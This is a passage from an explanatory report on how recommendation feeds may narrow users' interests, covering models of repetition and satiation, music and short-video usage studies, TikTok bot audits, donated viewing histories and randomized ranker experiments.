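| Strong liking at the start | Little or no further rise |
| Dislike at the start | No change, or liking falls further |
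| Items that all take one side | Opinion of the subject moves towards that side, most clearly when it is negative |

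## Fitting the effect of repetition to usage records

Laboratory experiments show that repetition can raise or lower liking, but they don't show how quickly either happens to someone using a feed. Platforms' usage records could help measure this. An investigator writes the suspected effect as an equation, works out what it predicts for a person who keeps seeing one topic, and checks the prediction against what people did in those records.

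### Three effects as equations

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) put three psychological effects into a common form. They describe the user's taste with a list of numbers, π, and each item with a similar list, v. Suppose the fitness viewer's taste is 0.2 for fitness and 0.8 for gardening, and a fitness video is 1 for fitness and 0 for gardening.

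Under mere exposure, her taste moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards whatever she has just seen:

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + α(vₜ − πₜ)

With α = 0.1, ten fitness videos in a row raise her taste for fitness from 0.2 to 0.72 and lower her taste for gardening from 0.8 to 0.28. If the run continues, only the taste for fitness remains.

Operant conditioning is learning from good and bad results. In this version, her taste moves towards an item that turns out better than she expected and away from one that turns out worse:

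πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + α|s|(±vₜ − πₜ)

The surprise s is the arctangent of her current rating minus a weighted average of her earlier ones, and the sign in front of v is the sign of s. (The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which contradicts its explanation.) If the ranker keeps showing fitness, her interest grows until her expectations catch up. One slightly disappointing video can then start a decline in her interest almost to zero, where it stays until her expectations are low enough for it to grow again. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological literature, so this equation in particular needs testing on real records.

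Hedonic adaptation is the return to a usual level of happiness after a change. Her taste drifts back to a baseline π̄, whatever the feed shows:

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + α(π̄ − πₜ)

The effects can also act at the same time. If her baseline for fitness is 0.2, and exposure pulls at a rate of 0.1 while adaptation pulls at 0.05, her taste for fitness settles at 0.73.

In all three models, taste stays within limits. Curmei and colleagues consider the unlimited interest in Jiang's model implausible, but they tested their own equations only in simulation. There, they built a ranker that recommended only items in the direction the user's taste was already moving. It changed her taste faster, yet it scored higher on two common measures, engagement and variety, than the ranker that best balances the two for a user with fixed tastes. More variety in a feed is therefore weak evidence that the ranker is not changing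 the user's tastes.

### Satiation that builds up and fades

None of these equations describes a person who tires of a topic and enjoys it again after a rest. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each topic its own satiation level s:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + noise

enjoyment = b − λsₜ

Here u is 1 if the ranker showed the topic at that step and 0 if it didn't. The factor γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step (it is not the discount factor of a planning ranker). The topic has value b when fresh, and each unit of satiation lowers that value by λ.

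Suppose γ = 0.8, λ = 0.15, there is no noise, and topic A is worth 1.0 when fresh. If the ranker shows A every time, satiation s rises until s = 0.8(s + 1), which gives s = 4. Enjoyment settles at 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.40.

If the ranker alternates A with topic B, which is worth only 0.7, satiation with each topic has two steps to fade between showings, so s = 0.64(s + 1), or about 1.78. A then gives 0.73 and B gives 0.43, an average of 0.58 per item. Including the weaker topic improves the feed because satiation with A fades while B is shown.

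| What the ranker shows | Average enjoyment per item, once settled |
|---|---|
| B every time | 0.10 |
| A every time | 0.40 |
| A and B in turn | 0.58 |
| A twice, then B once | 0.60 |

Even a short-sighted ranker would do well here if it kept track of satiation. It would show A four times, switch to B once A had fallen below 0.7, and soon settle into showing A two or three times for each B. Liu and colleagues prove that this short-sighted approach is the best possible when all topics are equally good and equally tiring, in which case it rotates them. When topics differ, it can be better to rest a favourite for longer than a short-sighted ranker would.

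To estimate γ and λ, Liu and colleagues show a topic many times in a row and record how far enjoyment has dropped since the first showing. In the example, the drops are 0, 0.12, 0.216 and 0.293. Each drop after the first is 0.8 times the one before, plus 0.12. A straight line through the pairs of successive drops has a slope of 0.8, which is γ, and dividing 0.12 by 0.8 gives λ = 0.15. Real reactions are noisy, and halving the error in the estimates takes about four times as many showings. The method also needs evenly spaced showings and a direct measure of enjoyment, which few platforms have. Liu and colleagues tried it only on simulated data.

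A break from a topic is a good way to distinguish the equations. Suppose the viewer sees only gardening videos for two weeks. If satiation had lowered her enjoyment of fitness videos, that enjoyment should recover. If mere exposure had raised her taste for fitness videos, the gardening videos should now reduce it.

### What people do with a song they keep hearing

The clearest records come from music, because people play the same song dozens of times. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) studied new releases on Deezer, the streaming service they work for. They followed 124 tracks from seven albums for two months and kept the 125,000 users who encountered at least one of the tracks 40 times. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a listen and anything shorter as a skip.

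The chance of listening followed an inverted U. The fitted equation for exposure number x was

P(listen) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a score into a probability. The peak comes at the twelfth exposure, but the curve is very flat. It gives a 78.9 percent chance of listening at the second exposure, 79.5 percent at the twelfth and 74.8 percent at the fortieth. The fitted rise is about half a percentage point, and the later fall is nearly five. (The real curve is not symmetrical, so the equation fits it imperfectly.) Listeners aged 21 or under showed a larger rise and fall. For 360 songs from classic rock albums, which most people probably knew already, the chance of listening only declined.

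People who encounter a new song 40 times in two months are mostly fans. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), the team's next study, included people with as few as five exposures. It covered 52,000 users and 13,700 tracks, and a user now had to play more than 80 percent of a track for it to count as a listen. All groups began by listening about 62 percent of the time. With repeated exposure, that share rose and then fell among people who encountered a song 17 times or more, but fell from the start among those with 5 to 16 exposures. This could happen because people stop playing songs that don't grow on them, so the pattern can't show that more plays would have made the last group like the songs.

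The *Ex2Vec* model places users and songs as points in a space. Each play temporarily moves a song closer to the user, and the song drifts back as the user forgets it. Interest is highest at a middle distance, so repetition raises interest in a song that starts far away and lowers it in one that is already close. The model predicted listens and skips with 64.3 percent balanced accuracy on pairs of users and songs that were not in its training data, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 59.9 percent for predicting that people would do the same as last time. Repetition therefore helps somewhat to predict what a listener does next, but leaves most of it unexplained.

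Rankers often treat a high play count as proof of liking. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, using about 11 million interactions by 40,600 Deezer users. A listener who has played a song 30 times and skipped it 30 times is as likely to skip it next time as to listen, despite the high count. The same listener may well prefer a song they have played five times and never skipped. When the researchers added a measure of how consistently a user played or skipped a song to a ranker, its recommendations became more accurate.

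In all these records, repetition depended partly on what listeners already liked. In *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery*, Manolovitz and Ogihara (2020) set the number of repetitions themselves. Over six weeks, 19 Spotify users each heard 30 unfamiliar songs, ten once, ten twice and ten three times. The researchers balanced the repeated songs by first rating, so that people didn't hear their favourites more often.

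Of the 379 songs that participants rated more than once on a three-point scale, 73 went up, 43 went down and 263 stayed the same. The 116 songs first rated "neutral" are the most informative, because they could move either way. Of these, 43 became liked and 20 became disliked. A month later, participants had gone back significantly more often to songs they had heard two or three times than to songs they had heard once, but the difference between two and three times was not significant. Memory may explain some of this, since participants most often forgot the names of songs they had heard once. The statistical tests treated hundreds of songs as independent although they came from 19 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

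### What people do with a run of similar videos

Records of video feeds mostly show fatigue. *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 34.2 million views by 7,176 Kuaishou users during one week of August 2020. People watched a smaller share of each video and spent less time in its comments when they saw more videos with the same tag in an hour, and also when less time had passed since the last such video. The paper shows the size of these drops only in a graph.

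This is weaker evidence of boredom than it looks, because fast swiping alone would link high counts with short views. Someone who watches fifty videos with one tag in an hour can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each. These were also very heavy users, averaging about 680 views a day.

Gao and colleagues estimate satisfaction as interest divided by (1 + e), where e is the overexposure from earlier videos. An earlier video adds more to e if it was recent and similar to the current one. With an interest of 0.8 and an e of 0.6, satisfaction is 0.5. In this model, unlike Liu's, a yoga video can tire someone of weightlifting. Oddly, an earlier video's effect fades more slowly the more similar it is to the current one, so the effect of an identical video never fades within a session.

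In *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison, between videos from a category Kuaishou users had already seen many times and videos from other categories shown at nearly the same moment. The share of videos that users properly watched fell more in the repeated category, which general tiredness can't explain.

Their ranker, FRec, compares each candidate with the user's recent videos and subtracts a predicted fatigue score from the predicted interest. They trained it on 805 million records from 38.5 million users, all from a single hour. In a seven-day test on millions of users, it had these effects compared with a strong existing model:

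| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.300% |
| Videos properly watched | +0.466% |
| Categories watched per user | +0.408% |
| Similarity within six consecutive videos | −0.136% |

The gains are small, though Kuaishou treats changes of this size as meaningful. FRec can't be used to test whether liking ever grows with repetition, because the researchers trained it on the assumption that repetition increases fatigue. They replaced some recent videos in users' histories with copies of the candidate video, and trained the model to predict more fatigue after the altered histories than after the originals.

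A simulation can assume fatigue even more directly. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) gives each simulated user a fatigue budget, reduces it with every action and ends the session when it runs out. These simulated users can help engineers compare rankers, but their fatigue isn't evidence about real people.

By contrast, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that readers in every experimental group were more likely to click on articles that repeated what they had already seen and covered less varied material. Familiarity or an existing interest in the subject might explain this.

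### When appreciation comes before boredom

The economist Samsun Knight has modelled what happens to a ranker if people need time to appreciate a style and later grow sick of it. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight (2026) explains that low engagement might then mean that the music is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it, and that a ranker can go wrong in two ways. It may model familiarity correctly but plan over months, while tastes take years to develop. Or it may attribute the effects of its own past choices to the quality of the music.

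A ranker that makes the second mistake can become very accurate and still serve people badly. It plays a good style until listeners tire of it, and plays a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that Knight calls this "straddling". The ranker never learns that a rest would restore listeners' enjoyment of the good style, and it eventually stops exploring.

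Some randomness can break this pattern. As an invented example, suppose a listener's favourite style has gone stale and is now worth 0.5 per play, while a new style is worth 0.2 at first and gains 0.1 with each play, up to 0.8. A ranker with accurate estimates never plays the new style, because 0.2 is less than 0.5. A ranker that sometimes overrates the new style will play it now and then. After four plays the new style is worth 0.6, so even an accurate ranker would choose it, and the listener has had a break from the favourite. Too much error does harm, because the ranker then ignores real differences in quality. In Knight's model, listeners' long-run welfare is highest at a moderate level of error.

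In Jiang's simulations, by contrast, a little noise made interests run away faster. In both models, noise leads the ranker to items that people come to like more with exposure. Knight counts this as a benefit because it raises enjoyment, and in Knight's model boredom stops liking from growing further.

Knight tested the argument with mathematical proofs and 1,000 simulated trials, but not with data on listeners. Deezer's records offer limited support, because they show the inverted U only for single songs over a few months, and the rise among fans was tiny. Knight's argument depends on a substantial rise for whole styles over years. People may also have limited patience for the unfamiliar. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that more novelty stops helping users after a point, and that those with short histories tend to reach that point sooner.

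### How the fit goes wrong

On a live platform, the ranker determines how often each user sees a topic. If it repeats fitness for people who finish fitness videos, the users who saw the most fitness will also be the ones who like it most, even if repetition has no effect. Adjusting for earlier watch time removes only part of this bias, because the ranker also uses information that an outside investigator lacks. Records in which chance or an experimenter set the number of repeats are much more useful, so records from any traffic where the platform picks items partly at random are worth requesting.

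The way a run ends can also mislead. If the ranker drops a topic after two skips, every run it cuts short ends with two skips. An investigator who aligns the runs by their last video will see interest seem to collapse at the end, even if no user became bored.

People who lose interest also drop out of the data. Suppose 50 viewers finish 90 percent of the fitness videos they are shown, another 50 finish half, and nobody's liking for them changes. The second group stops watching after ten videos. The average completion rate is 70 percent for the first ten videos and 90 percent from the eleventh on, so repetition seems to increase liking. Keeping only people who stayed for the whole run, as the first Deezer study did, avoids this false rise but leaves out those who got bored early. It is safer to plot each person's change and report separately how many people stopped at each point.

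People may not enjoy what they watch, so even a perfect fit to watch time may not measure enjoyment. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults were less satisfied with a feed that maximised engagement than with feeds they had curated themselves. One short-video platform has begun training its ranker on questionnaire answers about satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that watch time and time in the app rose in a seven-day test on 5.1 percent of the main traffic. Both are measures of engagement, so the results don't show that users enjoyed the videos more.

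The most useful addition to the fitness viewer's log would be a one-question rating after a few randomly chosen videos, some early in a run of fitness videos and some late. The investigator could then fit one curve to her watch time and another to her ratings. If her watch time holds steady while her ratings fall, a model fitted only to watch time would not capture her boredom.

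## Measuring narrowing on live platforms

Twelve of the twenty videos the fitness viewer checked were about fitness, but twenty is a small sample. If exactly half of her feed were about fitness, the count would vary by chance between about six and fourteen from day to day. In a sample of 200 videos, the measured share would usually fall between 43 and 57 percent. She also needs to know what her feed looked like before and whether the share is still rising.

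Outsiders can get longer records by running test accounts or collecting donated histories. Test accounts behave in a fixed way while a program records what the ranker shows them. Donated histories are activity files that users request from a platform and pass on to researchers.

### Setting up test accounts

Most recent audits with test accounts, or bots, have studied TikTok, whose "For You" feed depends little on whom a user follows. Unless a bot searches for its topic, the topic has to be common enough to appear in the feed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used gaming and food for this reason, so its results may not apply to rarer interests. In other audits, each account first searches for its topic and watches a few dozen of the results. This works for rare topics, but it skips the stage in which the ranker infers the interest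 without a search.

Bots react far more consistently than people. Baumann's bots liked every video on their topic, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. They left every other video after 5 to 10 percent of its length. A feed probably narrows faster for these bots than for a person. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) trained a bot to find the actions that best steer TikTok towards a topic. The bot got twice as much negative mental health content as a comparison run, which shows what the ranker can do but is weak evidence about a typical user's feed.

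The user action that most affects a feed also depends on the platform. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, found that the largest effects came from likes and viewing on YouTube's homepage, joining communities on Reddit, and following accounts on X, where the effect was moderate.

Some of a bot's actions may not register. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits and then requested their bots' account data. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, but those made in the mobile app appeared normally. Baumann's bots also used a web browser, so rewatching may have influenced their feeds more than liking and following did.

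A baseline shows what an account would have seen if it had shown no interest in the topic. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, paired each account that watched its topic with one that skipped every video. Baumann and colleagues tried to run neutral bots, but TikTok removed them, so the researchers used bots with other interests as the baseline. Gaming videos, for example, made up about 3 percent of what the food bots saw. That is probably less than a neutral account would see, because food videos had already crowded out other topics.

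An audit needs more than one bot and one baseline account, because two bots with identical instructions can get very different feeds. In Mosnar's audit, the hashtags in two such feeds overlapped by only about 10 percent. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this variation by completing 323 runs over 27 weeks, some of them with neutral accounts.

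Researchers cannot watch 100,000 videos, so they usually use a language model to classify which ones are on topic. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only the description and hashtags, so it would probably classify a workout video captioned "Monday mood" as off topic. Ibrahim and colleagues classified only videos with English transcripts, which were about a quarter of all recommendations. Classification errors distort the measured share most when a topic is rare. If 1 percent of a feed is about fitness and the model wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, the measured share is about 3 percent, and two thirds of that is error. If the model also controls the bot's reactions, each mistake also sends the ranker a false signal about the bot's interests.

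The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Mosnar and colleagues measured personalisation first by the popularity of the videos, which should fall as a feed becomes more specialised, and then by their hashtags. Which actions appeared to matter depended on the measure.

### Bots that like gaming, food or both

Baumann and colleagues ran 42 bots in the summer of 2024, 14 for each set of interests. Most ran for about a week and watched between 2,000 and 3,500 videos. The researchers used a statistical method to find the onset, the point where the share of on-topic videos jumped.

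| Bot's interest | On-topic share of all videos | Average onset |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 67.4% | after 66 videos |
| Food | 52.3% | after 140 videos |
| Both | 67.2% | after 93 videos |

Most onsets came within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of watching, and the 2026 journal version reports the same speed. The shares are less certain. The individual runs in the paper's appendix average about 75 percent for gaming (ranging from 53 to 92 percent) and 64 percent for food (ranging from 36.5 to 85.5 percent). Part of this variation is related to the start date. The two gaming bots that started on 4 June ended with 53 and 55 percent, and the two that started on 26 July ended with 91 and 89 percent. TikTok's ranker or its supply of videos may have changed in between, so the fourteen runs, which were spread over a summer, can't be treated as repeats of the same experiment.

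Two of the bots instructed to like gaming and food equally started on the same day, 16 July. One got a feed that was 81 percent food and less than 1 percent gaming, while the other got 79 percent gaming and 1 percent food. Neither bot was set to prefer one topic, so the ranker must have produced the difference, perhaps because one topic came up more often by chance in the first few dozen videos. This resembles the starved gardening topic described earlier, where a ranker stops showing something the user likes because of a few early reactions.

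Feeds with a larger share of on-topic videos had a smaller proportion of new hashtags. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming bots, −0.80 for food bots and −0.71 for bots with both interests. Of two gaming bots that each watched a little over 3,000 videos, the one with a 65 percent gaming feed came across 6,826 different hashtags, and the one with a 92 percent gaming feed came across 3,296. Some of this is automatic, since gaming videos share hashtags. The proportion of new hashtags also falls in any feed as the bot watches more, so a decline over time does not by itself show narrowing.

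### A plateau or a runaway spiral

Baumann and colleagues also counted which kind of video followed which. For food bots, the next video was about food 49.7 percent of the time after an off-topic video and 56 percent of the time after a food video. If these probabilities stay fixed, the long-run share of food videos, p, must satisfy

p = 0.497(1 − p) + 0.56p

which gives p = 0.497 / 0.937, or about 0.53. A feed that follows this rule settles at 53 percent within a few videos, whatever it starts with.

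This calculation assumes a plateau, so it cannot prove there was one. Fixed probabilities like these always lead to a fixed share, which will be close to the average of the record they came from, here 52.3 percent. If food had instead climbed steadily from 32 to 75 percent of the feed during the week, food videos would have bunched together towards the end, and the same count would have given almost exactly the same two probabilities.

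The gaming bots offer better evidence of a plateau. Their next video was about gaming 67 percent of the time after an off-topic video and 68.4 percent after a gaming video. If the gaming share was climbing steadily, so small a difference means it rose by at most about 20 percentage points, unless TikTok was deliberately spacing similar videos apart. The simplest check is to calculate the share for each day and see whether it is still rising on the last day. Baumann and colleagues saw the share rise sharply and then stay high, but they leave open whether it would level off, escalate or oscillate over a longer period.

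Ibrahim's audit is also evidence against a spiral. Its partisan accounts watched up to 400 political videos on the first day and up to 1,200 recommended videos over the next six days. The political share of their recommendations jumped after the first day and then declined, though it stayed well above that of the neutral accounts.

None of these tests can show how people react to repetition, because a bot's interest doesn't change. Baumann's bots responded to their two-thousandth gaming video exactly as they had to the first, so the experiment measured only the ranker's side of the feedback loop. A person who tired of gaming would start to skip videos, and the share of gaming videos would probably fall, while a person whose interest grew with each video might push it higher. Jiang's model describes runaway change in the user's interest, which bots can't confirm or refute because their interest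 is a fixed instruction. Researchers have also had bots copy real people's viewing histories on YouTube, but those bots can't lose interest either.

### Topics that TikTok reinforced and topics it damped

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts to test whether TikTok treats all topics alike. In the most informative part, 32 accounts each searched for one of four disputed topics and watched 25 videos that took one side of it. They then used the feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days, watching, liking and bookmarking any video that took the same side and any cooking video.

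| Starting topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on the topic in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos rose to between 60 and 80 percent of the feed after the first day and stayed there, except during two short periods when TikTok showed mostly unrelated material. In the other three groups, cooking eventually came to dominate. When another 32 accounts started with both cooking and a disputed topic, cooking dominated from early on, even after they searched for the disputed topic again on the third day.

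Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok holds back topics prone to misinformation. They point out that popularity alone can't explain the results, because vaccine hashtags are about as widely used as political ones. But the flat-earth accounts don't fit their suspicion well. Accounts that started with videos debunking the flat-earth idea saw about eight videos on the topic on average, so nearly all of the 735 flat-earth videos went to accounts that started with videos promoting it.

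The design may also have exaggerated the damping. An account that is rarely shown vaccine videos has few chances to like them, but it likes every cooking video it sees. A ranker with no rule about vaccines could therefore still replace vaccine videos with cooking videos. A comparison with accounts that skipped cooking videos would show how much of the damping came from this competition.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. Earlier audits had found that following accounts shaped the feed most, but when Mosnar and colleagues repeated them in early 2025, watch time had the strongest effect. SocialPilot's *How TikTok Recommends Videos #FYP (September 2026)* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, says that TikTok's American feed moved in April 2026 to a model that Oracle had retrained on US data. If that is right, Baumann's and Pecher's figures describe an earlier model.

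### What one reporter's account can show

In November 2026 the news site Futurism published a test of Instagram that used a single new account. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes searching for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". The results mixed ordinary posts with antisemitic ones. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour.

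One account is enough to show that this can happen and that Instagram was recommending posts its own rules appear to forbid, but not how often it happens. Two of Baumann's bots with identical instructions ended up with opposite feeds, and a reporter whose feed had stayed harmless would have had less reason to write about it.

The test also leaves the cause uncertain. The article says that the account only searched for neutral terms, but later says that the reporter tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, without liking or following any. Those taps may have mattered more than the searches. Meta objected that creating an account to engage with such content does not represent genuine use, but a curious or shocked teenager might tap on the same posts.

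A follow-up could settle much of this in a day. Ten new accounts would run the searches and tap on nothing, another ten would run them and open the hateful posts, and a third ten would search for something unrelated. Someone who didn't know which account was which would then label the first 200 posts in each feed.

### Histories from real users

Donated viewing histories come from real users, who can get bored. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues built a system to collect these histories for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). The system relies on European data protection law, which gives users the right to a copy of their data. A user requests the file in TikTok's settings, waits a few days and uploads it to the researchers' site, which first removes private messages and other personal details. The file lists every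 video viewed and when it started, along with likes, searches, shares and follows.

A donated watch history does not list how long the user watched each video. Researchers infer that from the time until the next video started, as *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) did with 100 donated histories. Someone who puts the phone down while a video loops will therefore seem very interested in it. The history also omits each video's topic, so researchers have to look up the description, which is impossible if the creator has since deleted the video.

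The people who donate their data are also unusual. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them never followed through, so at most one in seven donated. The study accepted only histories with at least 90 days of use, which excluded people who quit TikTok soon after trying it.

Zannettou and colleagues collected 9.2 million views from 347 users. Users left 55 percent of videos before the end, and that share stayed about the same over time, while their daily viewing time doubled within 80 days. The steady share gives no evidence that the ranker was learning their tastes better. But growing boredom could have cancelled out better recommendations, and these data can't separate the two effects.

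Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the same donations to estimate how much of a real feed follows from the user's past behaviour. They took the first 1,000 videos of 220 users and counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end.

Slightly more than half of the videos met the test. Some matches would occur by chance, so Vombatkere and colleagues also swapped videos between users at random, and about 20 percent still matched. Among videos shown to bots that watched, liked and followed at random, 31 percent matched. After allowing for chance, they conclude that TikTok chose 30 to 50 percent of videos based on users' interests. That share was roughly constant after the first 100 videos.

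That steadiness is some evidence against a spiral in real feeds, and it comes from people whose interests could change. But the measure would miss much of the narrowing. A user with ten interests and a user with one could both have half their videos marked as personalised, so a feed could narrow from ten topics to one without changing the score. The study also found that people with more personalised feeds liked and followed more, but its definition of a personalised video included liking and following, so some of that link comes from the definition itself.

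The Washington Post has since analysed single topics, using 14.8 million videos from nearly 900 American users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) carried the results. For each video on a topic, the Post compared the number of similar videos among the previous 50 and the next 50, depending on whether the user had watched it or skipped it. It took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for mental health. So if watching one mental health video added 0.22 such videos to the next 50, skipping one removed only 0.10. (Those two amounts are invented to match the ratio.)

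TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its system works. The method does have a weakness, because nobody assigned the watching and skipping at random. People who finish a mental health video may also search for the subject that evening, and those searches would bring more of the same. Videos on a topic can also make up a smaller share of a feed than the user feels they do. One woman in the article said she couldn't get ADHD videos off her feed, but about one in eleven of the videos she saw was about mental health.

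Counting topics in a donated history can also mislead, because small samples look narrow. Five videos can't cover more than five topics, however varied the feed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of news recommenders, measured variety with entropy, which is higher when items are spread more evenly over categories. Recommended articles scored 0.84 and clicked articles 0.54, but most of this gap came from sample size rather than from readers narrowing their own reading. Users see many more recommendations than they click, and when the study compared equal numbers of each for the same user, the gap shrank to 0.03.

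The fitness viewer can apply the same precaution to her own file. She would divide her history into blocks of 200 videos, label each video's topic without looking at the date, and plot the share of fitness videos in each block, starting before the first evening. A jump followed by a level line would mean that her feed had narrowed and then stopped narrowing. The plot can't show whether she or the ranker caused the jump, because the file reflects both what the ranker selected and what she searched for, followed and watched.

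## Separating the ranker's effect from the user's choices

If the fitness viewer took up running in the month her feed changed, searched for training plans and followed six trainers, the ranker may only have been responding to her new interest. To measure the ranker's contribution, an investigator would have to compare her feed with the one she would have had over the same weeks under a different ranker. Nobody can observe both feeds for one person, so researchers compare either large groups of users randomly assigned to different rankers or accounts with identical histories.

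The ranker's estimated effect depends on which other ranker it is compared with. In an invented example, a user's feed is 60 percent fitness videos. That share would be 50 percent under last year's version of the ranker, 8 percent if the app showed everyone its most popular videos, and 2 percent if it picked videos at random. The ranker has added 10, 52 or 58 percentage points, respectively. Comparing it with last year's version shows whether recent engineering narrowed the feed, while comparing it with random videos shows the total effect of personalisation.

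Many experiments use a chronological feed as the comparison. Kalra (2025) points out in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* that such a feed still depends on whom the user chose to follow. If the fitness viewer follows six trainers and little else, her chronological feed will be mostly fitness too.

### Experiments on real platforms

A platform can separate the ranker's effect from users' choices most cleanly by assigning users to rankers at random. Apart from the ranker, the groups then differ only by chance.

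*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019. The 852,937 subscribers in the experiment had never played a podcast on Spotify, and each saw a shelf of ten to try. For about half, a neural network picked the ten based on their music history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

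The personalised shelf raised podcast plays per user by 28.9 percent. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of each person's plays across thirteen categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their plays equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. The result depends on whom one counts:

| Users counted | Change in variety per person with the personalised shelf |
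|---|---|
| Everyone, including people who played no podcasts | +21.2% |
| People who played at least one podcast | −11.5% |
| People who would have played one with either shelf (estimated) | −11.3% |

The top row rises because someone who plays nothing scores 0, and the personalised shelf got 36 percent more people to start listening. The bottom row is the fairest comparison, although it relies on a statistical model to estimate who belongs in it. Personalisation narrowed those people's listening, but it also made listeners about 6 percent more different from one another.

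The size of the fall is uncertain. About two thirds of podcasts had only one category label, and Holtz and colleagues could not tell how far the personalised shelf had led people to podcasts with fewer labels. The experiment also had no feedback loop, because Spotify fixed the ten suggestions in advance and hid the shelf as soon as a user played or followed any podcast. It therefore shows that personalised suggestions can narrow what people choose even before the ranker learns from their reactions. A ranker that learns from those reactions might narrow their choices further.

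Kalra's experiment removed personalisation from a whole feed. It ran from February to December 2023 on TipTop, Kalra's name for an Indian app similar to TikTok. The app gave 2 million users a feed based on a preference profile drawn at random from around the average user's, while 6 million kept the normal ranker. The main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users who had the app in Hindi.

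Kalra concentrated on "toxic" posts, which a Google tool rates as rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Many of the political ones attacked India's Muslim minority. Users saw these numbers of toxic posts in a month:

| Exposure to toxic posts before the trial | Normal ranker | Random profile |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 13 |
| Average user | 19 | 14 |
| Highest | 38 | about 19 |

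The normal ranker had been showing the heaviest viewers far more toxic posts than a random profile would, and the lightest viewers fewer. The heaviest viewers saw fewer toxic posts partly because they looked at 23 percent fewer posts overall, but the toxic share of what they saw also fell by roughly a third.

Users' sharing changed less than their feeds. The average user saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 percent fewer, and became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. Time on the app fell by 35 percent, and in a later survey the users who had seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra concludes that existing tastes mostly determine what people share. But that conclusion comes from a model in which tastes are fixed and each user's feed matched their taste exactly before the trial. If the ranker had given a user a taste for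 toxic posts a year earlier, the model would treat that taste as the user's own.

For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on an unchanged personalised ranker while others received every improvement its engineers released. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8.6 million of these subscribers. The improved ranker increased the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent and moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

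These results count titles rather than topics. A viewer who replaces one hit crime series with three lesser-known ones has watched more titles but still only crime. The results also don't compare personalisation with no personalisation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a separate study of Netflix, uses a model to make that comparison. It estimates that ranking by popularity would reduce engagement by 12 percent and also reduce the variety of what people watch. A popularity ranking steers everyone towards the same titles, so personalisation can easily score well on a measure of variety across users. The Spotify experiment shows why researchers also need to measure variety for each user.

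Personalisation doesn't always narrow what individuals consume. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), news readers with personalised recommendations explored a broader range of articles per day than a control group. Holtz and colleagues discuss an online retail experiment in which recommendations left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or raised it.

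### Experiments on imitation sites

Researchers without access to a platform can build their own. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 American participants.

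In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. With the "slanted" ranker, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two for the "balanced" ranker. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again right after. People who already leaned to one side always started with a video from that side.

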